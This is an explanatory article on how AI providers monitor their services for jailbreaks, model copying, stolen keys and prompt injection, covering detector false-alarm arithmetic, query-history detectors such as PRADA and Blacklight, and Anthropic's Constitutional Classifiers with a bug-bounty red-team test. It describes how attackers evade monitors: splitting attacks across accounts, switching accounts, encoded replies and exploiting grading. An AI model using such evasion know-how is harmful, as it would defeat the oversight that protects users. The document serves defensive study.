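# Monitoring AI services for attacks and responding to them

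## What is monitored, and why rare attacks are hard to find

An AI service is a model that people, or programs working for them, use over a network. They send it text, images or files, and it returns an answer or carries out a task. Most of this traffic is harmless, but a small part comes from people who want help with a crime, want to copy the model, are using somebody else's account, or have hidden instructions in a document in the hope that a model will follow them. Monitoring means continuously collecting and analyzing a service's traffic to find such attacks and abuse. When the people who run the service find one, they may do anything from withholding one answer to suing the group behind a campaign.

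Three parties monitor AI services, and each can observe things that the other two cannot. The model's provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and usually runs it. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, rents out models from its own data centres, including models that other companies trained. The customer builds an application on the model and offers it to staff or the public.

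### The path of a request

Suppose a travel agency has built a booking assistant on a commercial model, and a traveller types a question into it. The agency has an account with the provider or the cloud host, which records its name, billing address and means of payment. The assistant identifies this account by sending a key, a secret string of characters, with every request. Anyone who gets hold of the key can impersonate the agency. The provider can see which key came with a request, the network address it came from, when it arrived and the volume of requests, but only the agency knows which traveller was typing.

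Many applications send their requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them to one or more models. The provider then sees all the agency's travellers as one busy customer. Safety identifiers partly solve this problem. Each is a code that stands for one end user without naming that person. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a gateway passes the code on, so that a provider can act against one user without affecting the customer's other traffic. OpenAI recommends these identifiers in its developer guidance but does not require them, and they do not carry over between its programming interfaces.

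At the model itself, the provider can read the whole input and output, including the agency's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. It can also read the protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and that providers withhold from users. Classifiers run at this point. They are models that score an input, an output or a conversation on whether it belongs to a forbidden or suspicious class.

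If the agency rents the model from a cloud host, the host has much of this view instead of the model's provider. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, providers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for the same period, with an exception for some eligible customers, and may have people review the flagged part. AWS does not share the stored text with the providers, although in documentation from April 2026 it reserved the right to share classifier metrics with them. So if a person uses Claude through Anthropic one day and through Bedrock the next, each company has only part of the record of that person's use.

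The traveller may then ask the assistant to read a hotel's web page or send an email. The model writes a tool call, software runs it, and the result returns to the model as text. The provider can read the call and the result. The agency can see in its own systems which message was sent, which file the assistant opened and which payment went through. If the tool belongs to an outside company, there is another log that neither the provider nor the agency controls. OpenAI warns its customers that data sent to such tool servers is subject to those companies' retention rules.

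The provider cannot see what happens to an answer after it reaches the traveller. If someone copies a program out of a chat window and runs it elsewhere, the AI service has no record of the program being run. The provider has only its logs of what passed through the service. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The customer can also keep its own logs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of controls from the American research institute, recommends regularly auditing interactions with the model, both for internal use and for products that outsiders use.

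### Four kinds of hostile traffic

A signal is an observable feature of traffic, such as its content, timing, payment or network address, that is evidence for or against an attack. Which signals matter depends on who the attacker is and what they want.

Users misuse a service when they seek help that the provider forbids, for example with malware or fraud. They may try a jailbreak, an input written to make the model give help that it is trained to refuse. The content of the conversation is the natural signal to monitor, because the harmful purpose usually has to appear somewhere in the words.

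In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's outputs without authorisation to train another model on them. Each question may be harmless on its own, so the questions' volume, regularity and range of topics are better evidence of an attack than any single question.

When an intruder uses a stolen key, the account holder is the victim. The intruder may request anything, whether forbidden or permitted, so the useful signal is a change in the account's usual activity, such as a new network address or an overnight jump in the bill.

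In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, and the model may follow them against its user's interest. The attacker does not need an account with the service. The user's request is legitimate, so a detector that looks for bad intentions in the user's words will not find the attack.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this last difference matters. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools. In some transcripts, a user had split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. Others contained planted instructions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Monitors that judged the content of the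 conversation reached only 0.52 on planted instructions, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions reached 0.99 on those and 0.95 on the split-up jobs. A language model wrote the agents' turns and simulated the tool results, so the cases may be tidier than live traffic. Still, the gap is wide enough to justify monitoring what an agent does as well as what people write to it.

### What a judgement is about

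A monitor can assess a single exchange, meaning one input and its answer, or a whole conversation, where earlier questions can change the meaning of one that looks harmless alone. It can also assess an account, including weeks of history, payments and earlier warnings. The largest unit is the account cluster, a set of accounts that an analyst or a program has linked because shared signals suggest they are run together.

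Attackers have an obvious reason to split an attack so that each conversation the defender checks contains only part of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this tactic with difficult security exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack that was split into steps within one conversation. When similar attacks were spread across separate accounts, it caught only about 20% of them at modest false alarm rates, because no single conversation contained enough of the evidence.

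Monitoring larger units, such as clusters of accounts, introduces other mistakes. Forty students who paste the same homework into forty accounts on the same evening, from one university network, resemble a coordinated operation in several respects. A mistake about a cluster also affects everyone in it.

### Screening and later analysis

Some checks run while the service is producing an answer and can still stop it, while others run afterwards on stored traffic. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes a product that uses both. A content filter runs as the service processes each prompt, and abuse monitoring looks for recurring behaviour in prompts and outputs that Microsoft stores for up to 30 days.

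Screening has to be fast and use little compute, since every user waits for it. Later analysis can use a slower model or a human reader, and it can compare thousands of conversations, but it cannot retrieve a file that has already been sent out. There may be little time to intervene. Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each transcript, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it executes the attacker's goal. The median window was 10 messages long for jobs the user split into steps, and 2 for planted instructions. A flag before the window interrupts a task in which nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm. Later analysis is therefore useful mainly against threats that recur, such as a copying campaign that runs for weeks or a banned customer who returns.

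Detecting misuse that shows up only across many requests also requires someone to keep the data, and customers with medical or financial records often object. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days for this reason. It gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variants of one prompt. Each is a single odd request among millions, so the attack can be detected only by looking at the requests together. Eligible business customers can have their data exempted for a limited time, though Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to them.

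OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) proposes another arrangement. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems search it for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI published no detection rates with the proposal. One weakness is that investigators who want to read the suspicious text have to ask the customer for it, even though the customer is sometimes the suspect.

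### Why most alarms are false

Four quantities describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is hostile before any detector is applied. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

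precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If a service has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are hostile, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would look excellent in most tests. On this service, it would flag 95 hostile conversations and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 95 out of roughly 10,095, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open more than a hundred harmless conversations for every real attack.

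A second check can then be run on only the conversations the first one flagged. If it has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 90 hostile conversations and about 100 harmless ones remain. Precision rises to about 47%, and human reviewers have 190 cases to read each day instead of 10,000. Because the second check runs on only one conversation in a thousand, it can be slow and expensive. Anthropic's screening system, described in a later section, uses this approach.

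The 47% figure assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning that a harmless conversation the first check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be wrongly flagged by the second. This assumption is doubtful because the 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations don't come from a random sample of users. Many come from chemistry teachers, crime novelists and professional network security testers, and whatever misled one classifier about these users may well mislead another.

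| Stage | Hostile | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second check that wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless cases | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The same, but it wrongly passes on 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The second check repeats every decision of the first | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

Overlap between the two checks does most of its harm when both flag the same harmless cases. It does less harm to the detection of attacks. The second check cannot recover the five attacks that the first one missed, and if both tend to catch the same attacks, slightly more than 90 remain flagged after both. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the account's payment history instead of the same text, may therefore help more than a better classifier of the same sort.

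Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the make-up of harmless traffic affects a detector's precision. Their detectors search the records of an agent's tool calls for signs of planted instructions. One had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. When the researchers varied only the share of attack-like cases among the harmless sessions, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. By the formula above, that range implies the detector wrongly flagged attack-like sessions more than three times as often as other harmless ones.

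A base rate of 2% is also two thousand times the rate in the worked example. Published tests are even less like live conditions. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The first detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting recall under a cap on the false positive rate, a measure that does not depend on the base rate. But their cap is 10%, and a detector at that cap would flag a million harmless conversations a day on the imagined service.

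The same problem arises outside AI. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) does the same calculation for a small computer network. It assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, whereas keeping perfect recall but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. The paper concludes that the false alarm rate limits such systems far more than recall does. As a rule of thumb, half of all alarms are real when the false positive rate equals the base rate times the recall.

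Studies of operators in power stations and mills also suggested to Axelsson that most would lose all faith in an alarm that is false half the time, although he found no experiments on computer security. By that standard, even 47% is borderline. Reviewers whose whole job is to read flagged cases can probably tolerate false alarms better than an administrator with other work to do.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to establish. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial filter for harmful text, used 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each of three categories and found no false flags. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 1% of the traffic were harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items with no false flags. A detector's actual rate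 can also differ from the rate it was set to. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), detectors set to a 1% false positive rate produced rates between 0.7% and 11.6%.

One way around the problem is to wait for repeated flags before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. If a harmless account holds 20 conversations a week and each has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags in that week is about one in 900,000. But this calculation, too, assumes that the flags are independent. A professional who tests networks for weaknesses will set off the same classifier every working day, so for that person a third flag adds almost no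 evidence to the first.

### From a flag to a response

How sure a provider has to be before acting depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, no text appears. A harmless user loses only a few seconds, so even a detector with 0.9% precision can reasonably trigger a delay. Blocking a single answer is a bit harsher, but it doesn't require the user's history, so it is the natural choice where the provider keeps no data.

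A stronger response is to restrict a feature or a model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily withdraw access to its most capable models for hacking-related work when suspicious activity passes a set threshold. OpenAI admits that this sometimes catches legitimate security research, and customers who cannot wait for the seven-day restriction to end can appeal. Providers can also ask for verification to separate legitimate users from attackers. OpenAI runs a reviewed access programme for security professionals. AWS may write to a customer to ask how it uses Bedrock, and suspension follows if the customer does not reply.

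A ban needs much firmer evidence. OpenAI blocks an end user's safety identifier only for what it calls a high-confidence violation, and says it currently cannot unblock one. If a customer sends no identifiers, its whole organisation may lose access because of what one user did.

The remaining responses go beyond a single account. A provider can change the product, for instance by closing the feature that an attack relied on. This doesn't require judging any individual user, but it affects everyone who used the feature. The provider can also warn victims, inform the police, or share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an address or file hash that others can use to recognise the same attacker. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Finally, the provider can go to court, which is slow and public and makes sense mainly against people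 who are likely to come back after every ban.

### Attackers who learn

Each of these responses also reveals information to the attacker. The sender can learn from an error message that an attempt was noticed, and from a series of errors roughly where the limit lies. An adaptive attacker is one who learns how a detector behaves and changes tactics to avoid it. Axelsson had already listed the possibilities for computer networks: attackers would target the detection system itself, and where a system learns what is normal from past behaviour, a patient intruder could train it to treat hostile activity as normal.

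The simplest way to get around a ban is to open a new account. OpenAI tells its customers that blocking a user works only if they can keep that user from signing up again. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes, however, that switching accounts takes effort, because the attacker must find new payment and verification methods each time, and that rapid switching may create new anomalies for the platform to detect. An attacker who evades content checks this way can therefore produce signals about identity, which is a reason to collect signals about both.

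Because attackers adapt, the recall figures above can go out of date. A detector that caught 95% of last month's attacks may catch far fewer once attackers have studied it, while its false positives continue as before. Researchers seldom test for this. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers, and their own experiments assume an attacker who does not adapt.

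## Detecting attacks from sequences of queries: PRADA, stateful detection and Blacklight

Stateful detection means keeping earlier queries and using them to judge each new one. Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups developed it to protect image classifiers, models that receive a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". The classifier is the attacker's target, and the detector is separate software that reads the incoming pictures. Images are easier to compare than conversations because a digital picture is already a list of numbers, and a program can measure the distance between two lists. Monitors that keep histories for language models, covered in a later section, start from the same idea.

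### Why attackers send related queries

An outsider trying to fool an image classifier can only send it pictures and read the labels it returns. The usual goal is an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker finds one by trial and error, using each label to choose the next small alteration. A label carries little information, so the search takes thousands of queries, many of them near-copies of one another. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 14,720 queries to make one adversarial example with one published method and 325,200 with another. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive queries in such attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

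Other attackers want to copy the classifier. They collect its labels for many pictures and train a substitute on them, much as in a distillation attack on a language model. An attacker with only a few real pictures can generate synthetic ones from them. The generating program sets how far each new picture lies from the earlier ones, so these distances tend to be unnaturally regular, even if the pictures aren't near-copies of each other.

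Some attacks leave neither trace. An attacker can prepare an adversarial example offline on a different model and send only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues say their detector cannot catch this. An attacker who will accept any mistake can also send ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' experiments was 92% accurate, so this would take about 13 pictures on average.

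### PRADA: distances between one client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented what they believed was the first general method for detecting the copying of neural networks. When a client sends a picture *x*, PRADA compares it with earlier pictures from the same client that received the same label, and records the distance to the nearest one:

*d*(*x*) = min ‖*x* − *y*‖, over all pictures *y* in the reference set *G*

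The distance ‖*x* − *y*‖ is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. *G* excludes any picture within a cut-off distance of one already in it, which saves memory. The cut-off is the mean of the distances recorded for *G*, minus one standard deviation.

The distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary client's pictures to do the same, whereas a program that moves a fixed step away from earlier pictures would produce a spike at that distance. But the theory covers random pairs, and PRADA records the distance from each new picture to the nearest of many earlier ones, so only experiments can show whether real clients' distances follow a normal distribution.

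PRADA waits until it has more than 100 distances, discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean, and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality to the rest:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢd*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*dᵢ* − *d̄*)²

Here *d*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, *d̄* is their mean, and the constants *aᵢ* reflect the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold δ.

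The researchers tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and one for German road signs (GTSRB). Of the four attacks, two came from earlier papers by Tramèr, Papernot and their colleagues, and the researchers devised the other two, T-RND and COLOR. To measure false positives, they simulated 30 harmless clients who sent 6,000 pictures each, and counted the blocks of 50 queries in which PRADA raised an alarm. The last four columns of the table give the number of queries before detection.

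| Classifier | δ | False positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one test | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker ran out of real pictures and switched to synthetic ones, which happened after 100 queries for digits and 430 for road signs. This is early, since Papernot's attack needed about 100,000 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on 95% of test digits.

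Juuti and colleagues picked thresholds after seeing how the same harmless clients scored, which partly explains the false positive rates of zero. The last row omits a test that imitated a self-driving car photographing each road sign 30 times as it approached. Photographs of the same sign are naturally similar, and they set off many false alarms at the threshold needed to catch T-RND. The researchers concluded that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every use.

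### Chen and colleagues: the average distance to 50 neighbours

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of what people mean by similar. If a photograph of a dog shifts slightly to the left, most of the numbers change, but it is still the same dog. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers that stay close together when the pictures look alike. During training, the network receives a penalty for every pair of pictures. For a picture and an altered copy of it, the penalty is the squared distance between their encodings. For two unrelated pictures, it is

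max(0, 10 − squared distance)

so the network has no reason to push them further apart once their distance exceeds √10, or about 3.2.

The detector stores the encodings of a user's earlier queries. For each new query *q*, it finds the 50 nearest and averages the distances:

*s*(*q*) = (1/50) × Σ ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*qⱼ*)‖

where *E* is the encoder and *q*₁ to *q*₅₀ are the nearest neighbours. If *s*(*q*) is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. Because the score is an average, a user who uploads one photograph twice has one very close neighbour and 49 distant ones, and usually stays above the threshold. The drawback is that the detector cannot flag anything before the 51st query. After a flag, it clears the stored history, and the service bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries to make it harder for the attacker to tell which query led to the ban.

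The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attack that took 14,720 queries triggered 288 detections, and the one that took 325,200 triggered 6,377. Both come to one detection every 51 queries, which is this detector's maximum rate. The attack that Chen and colleagues found most effective against their detector still triggered 97 detections per adversarial example.

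They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if these arrived in random order, but did not measure a false positive rate in use. They noted that a real service might need a lower rate, and it probably would. If 0.1% held for a customer's own traffic and the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and a single flag can lead to the loss of the account. The detector is also more likely to falsely flag a real user who sends twenty photos of the same object than a random stream of unrelated pictures.

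### Blacklight: matching compact fingerprints

Blacklight looks for individual pairs of nearly identical pictures, and it ignores which account sent them. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint in four steps:

1. Round every pixel value down to one of a few levels, so that tiny alterations usually disappear.
2. Write the pixels in one long row and cut out every overlapping segment of a fixed length, usually 20 values.
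3. Apply a hash function to each segment. A hash function turns data into a number that looks random, always gives the same number for the same data, and is practically impossible to run backwards.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a new picture if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those in any stored fingerprint. It also uses secret random values in the rounding and hashing, so an outsider cannot calculate a picture's fingerprint.

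The following toy example leaves out the secret values. Each picture has eight pixels, rounding means dividing by 50 and dropping the remainder, segments are three values long, and a fingerprint has four hashes. The hashes are invented two-digit numbers, shown in brackets. Two fingerprints match if they share more than two hashes.

| | Picture A | Picture B, a slight alteration of A | Picture C, unrelated |
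|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 12, 60, 130, 210, 215, 90, 40, 152 | 14, 58, 133, 207, 218, 88, 43, 149 | 200, 30, 75, 110, 20, 240, 135, 65 |
| Rounded | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 3 | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 2 | 4 0 1 2 0 4 2 1 |
| Segments and hashes | 012 (71), 124 (35), 244 (88), 441 (12), 410 (94), 103 (56) | 012 (71), 124 (35), 244 (88), 441 (12), 410 (94), 102 (27) | 401 (63), 012 (71), 120 (9), 204 (82), 042 (47), 421 (90) |
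| Fingerprint | 94, 88, 71, 56 | 94, 88, 71, 35 | 90, 82, 71, 63 |
| Hashes shared with A | | 3, so flagged | 1, so not flagged |

A and B differ in all eight pixels, but after rounding they differ in only one, which affects only the last segment. C shares one segment with A by coincidence, so a single matching hash must not be enough to flag a query.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *Blacklight*, calculated how fast the number of matching hashes falls as two pictures diverge. If the pictures yield *N* hashes each and differ in *D* of them, the chance of a flag is at most the chance that 50 random draws from the *N* hashes include more than 25 shared ones. The average number of shared hashes drawn is 50 × (1 − *D*/*N*). A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 hashes, one per segment, so the average is about 47 if two pictures differ in 200 hashes and between two and three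 if they differ in 2,900. Because the probability of a flag drops steeply between these cases, the exact threshold matters little for pictures that are nearly identical or clearly different.

In the final 2022 version, the researchers ran eight attacks against four classifiers, one for each of the two data sets Juuti and colleagues used, one for CIFAR-10, and one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Blacklight detected every attack. For seven of the eight, it needed 2 to 8 queries on average to detect the attack, and it flagged more than 96% of the attack's queries. The eighth, which starts from a different picture and approaches its target slowly, took 18 to 42 queries to detect. When Blacklight rejected each query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some would have failed anyway, since one attack on the digit classifier succeeded only 1%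 of the time without any defence. But on CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time without Blacklight.

Blacklight's false positive rate stayed below 0.1% on the four test collections. On photographs from the website Flickr, 80,000 for each of 20 search terms, it ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The researchers had set aside exact duplicates, including 3,298 among the toaster photographs alone. A public service would have to handle duplicates, because thousands of people may upload the same popular picture on the same day. But Blacklight can tolerate more false positives than a detector whose flags lead to bans, because each one only causes a single query to be rejected.

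When Li and colleagues replaced the fingerprints with a looser measure of similarity, a common technique for recognising altered copies of a picture, false positives rose above 10% on the Flickr photographs and to 67% on video frames. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives, and derived upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of similarity measures can reach.

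### Storing and searching the past

PRADA requires the service to keep copies of its customers' pictures. After 6,000 queries, one client's reference set took up between 1 and 30 megabytes, which Juuti and colleagues considered reasonable for a few hundred clients at once. Chen and colleagues' detector instead stores a 512-byte encoding of each query. They calculated that a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time, would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost at most 14 cents a month to store.

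A Blacklight fingerprint is larger than that encoding. Its fifty 32-byte hashes take up 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 2 gigabytes per million queries. Its advantage is search speed. Li and colleagues took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel. Blacklight instead keeps an index that lists the pictures containing each hash. It looks up the new picture's 50 hashes and finds the earlier picture that shares the most of them. This normally takes about the same time however many pictures are in the index. In the 2020 tests, Li and colleagues checked a query against 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

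Fingerprints still take up a lot of storage on a large service. Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million pictures a day, which would produce about 480 gigabytes of fingerprints at 1.6 kilobytes per picture. Li and colleagues therefore expect a service to clear its history every day or two, which would also delete any evidence of slower attacks.

### When the attacker has many accounts

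PRADA and the 50-neighbour detector keep a separate history for each account, so the service answers dozens of queries from every new account before an alarm is possible. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the neighbour detector needed 52 to 54 queries per account to detect an attack, and PRADA needed 111 to 115. In one attack they traced, the attacker moved to a new account after each ban. The neighbour detector stopped 6 of the 328 queries, and the other 322 were enough to complete the attack. Across five attacks in the 2020 comparison, persistent attackers like this one succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the neighbour detector and never against Blacklight.

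Chen and colleagues had anticipated that attackers would switch accounts, and counted the accounts as a cost of the attack. They reckoned that an attacker detected 288 times while making a single adversarial example would need 288 accounts, each with its own payment card or phone number. Li and colleagues reply that attackers can get accounts cheaply and in bulk. The two groups disagree about the price of an account, which depends on how strictly a service checks new customers and has little to do with the mathematics of either detector.

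The older methods work poorly even when all customers are treated as one account. With a million CIFAR-10 pictures in the history, the neighbour detector took 240 times as long as the classifier to process a query, and PRADA took 68 times as long. PRADA also lost much of its accuracy, because one query hardly changes the distribution of a million distances. Blacklight can pool everyone's queries because it can still detect a match between two pictures however many others are in the history. This works only against attacks that produce near-copies, and Li and colleagues leave attacks that train a substitute model to other defences.

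According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), adaptive attackers could evade four such detectors, including Blacklight and the neighbour detector.

### Query histories and model copying since 2025

PRADA's premise that copying produces oddly spaced queries does not hold for newer ways of copying classifiers. *D-ADD* (2025) confirms that PRADA works against the older type of attack, which builds synthetic pictures from real ones. But some attackers send large numbers of natural pictures from another collection. In the *D-ADD* experiments, PRADA could not distinguish these queries from ordinary use, because the distances between natural pictures look ordinary whoever sends them. The odd spacing that PRADA detects arose because attackers had too few real pictures, and large collections are now easy to obtain.

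Recent work on language models still compares distributions but no longer assumes a bell curve. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses an encoder to turn each query into a list of numbers, then compares a window of recent queries with a stored set of harmless queries from past customer use. This suits text better, because there is little reason to expect distances between texts to follow any particular curve. But because the comparison relies on past queries, a legitimate customer with an unusual new product may look like an attacker.

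The window can hold the queries of one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, and the choice matters because an attacker can spread queries across many accounts. If a share *ε* of the queries in a window is hostile, the average encoding shifts by only *ε* times the gap between hostile and ordinary queries. Random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. A detector based on averages therefore needs about 10,000 times as many queries to detect a campaign that makes up 1% of a window as it would if the whole window were hostile. This estimate assumes that ordinary traffic stays the same, but exam season or a popular new app could easily shift the average by more than the campaign does. Grouping a campaign's accounts before the comparison raises *ε*, so account clusters are valuable against the large copying campaigns described in a later section.

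By October 2026, researchers were treating query detection as one defence among several. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, places PRADA and two other query detectors at the first stage of an attack, before the model has answered. Defences at later stages change the answers to make them less useful for training, or embed a signal that the owner can look for in a suspected copy. The benchmark measures each type separately. A query detector succeeds if it recognises a hostile stream of queries, while altered answers succeed only if the model trained on them performs worse.

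## Screening every exchange as it happens: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Checking query histories works against attacks that take hundreds of requests, but it does little to stop someone who can get a full answer about nerve gas from a language model with one well-disguised question. To prevent that, the provider has to judge the text itself before it reaches the user. Anthropic has built two generations of a system for this, called Constitutional Classifiers.

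*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers, which the researchers designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons. The researchers reasoned that a novice who wants to build such a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works on one question in ten would be little help.

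### Written rules, synthetic examples and two classifiers

The system starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The chemical weapons version blocks help with producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled agents and with getting around export checks. It allows school chemistry, cooking chemistry and the safe storage of household products. It also counts unrelated crimes, such as making a fake ID, as harmless, so that the classifiers learn to flag only chemical weapons content.

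Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions for each category, and then answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models and other programs translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add a stock of harmless questions and answers from outside contractors.

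When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. Including examples of allowed content improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that can tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry can be stricter without blocking schoolwork.

The input classifier is a language model that assesses the user's prompt. It also blocks any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code is for, because the model could then answer in a form that the output classifier cannot read.

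The output classifier reads only the answer. It updates its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the service stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. The classifier therefore has to predict from the opening of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × *L*(text) + Σ BCE(*y*, *pₜ*)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *pₜ* is the predicted probability of harm after token *t*. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from *y*. The first term, with weight λ, penalises the classifier for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. For *pₜ*, the researchers blended the score at the current token, *sₜ*, with the highest score so far:

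*pₜ* = (1 − ω) × *sₜ* + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *sₜ*)

The maximum matches how the classifier works in practice, because a single high score ends the answer. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token per answer. The researchers therefore started with ω at 0 and raised it to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Two tests of two different systems

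Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). Of these, 183 actively took part. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

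None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant answered six questions across all attempts. Many of the higher scores came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost innocent, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. One apparent complete success came from a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

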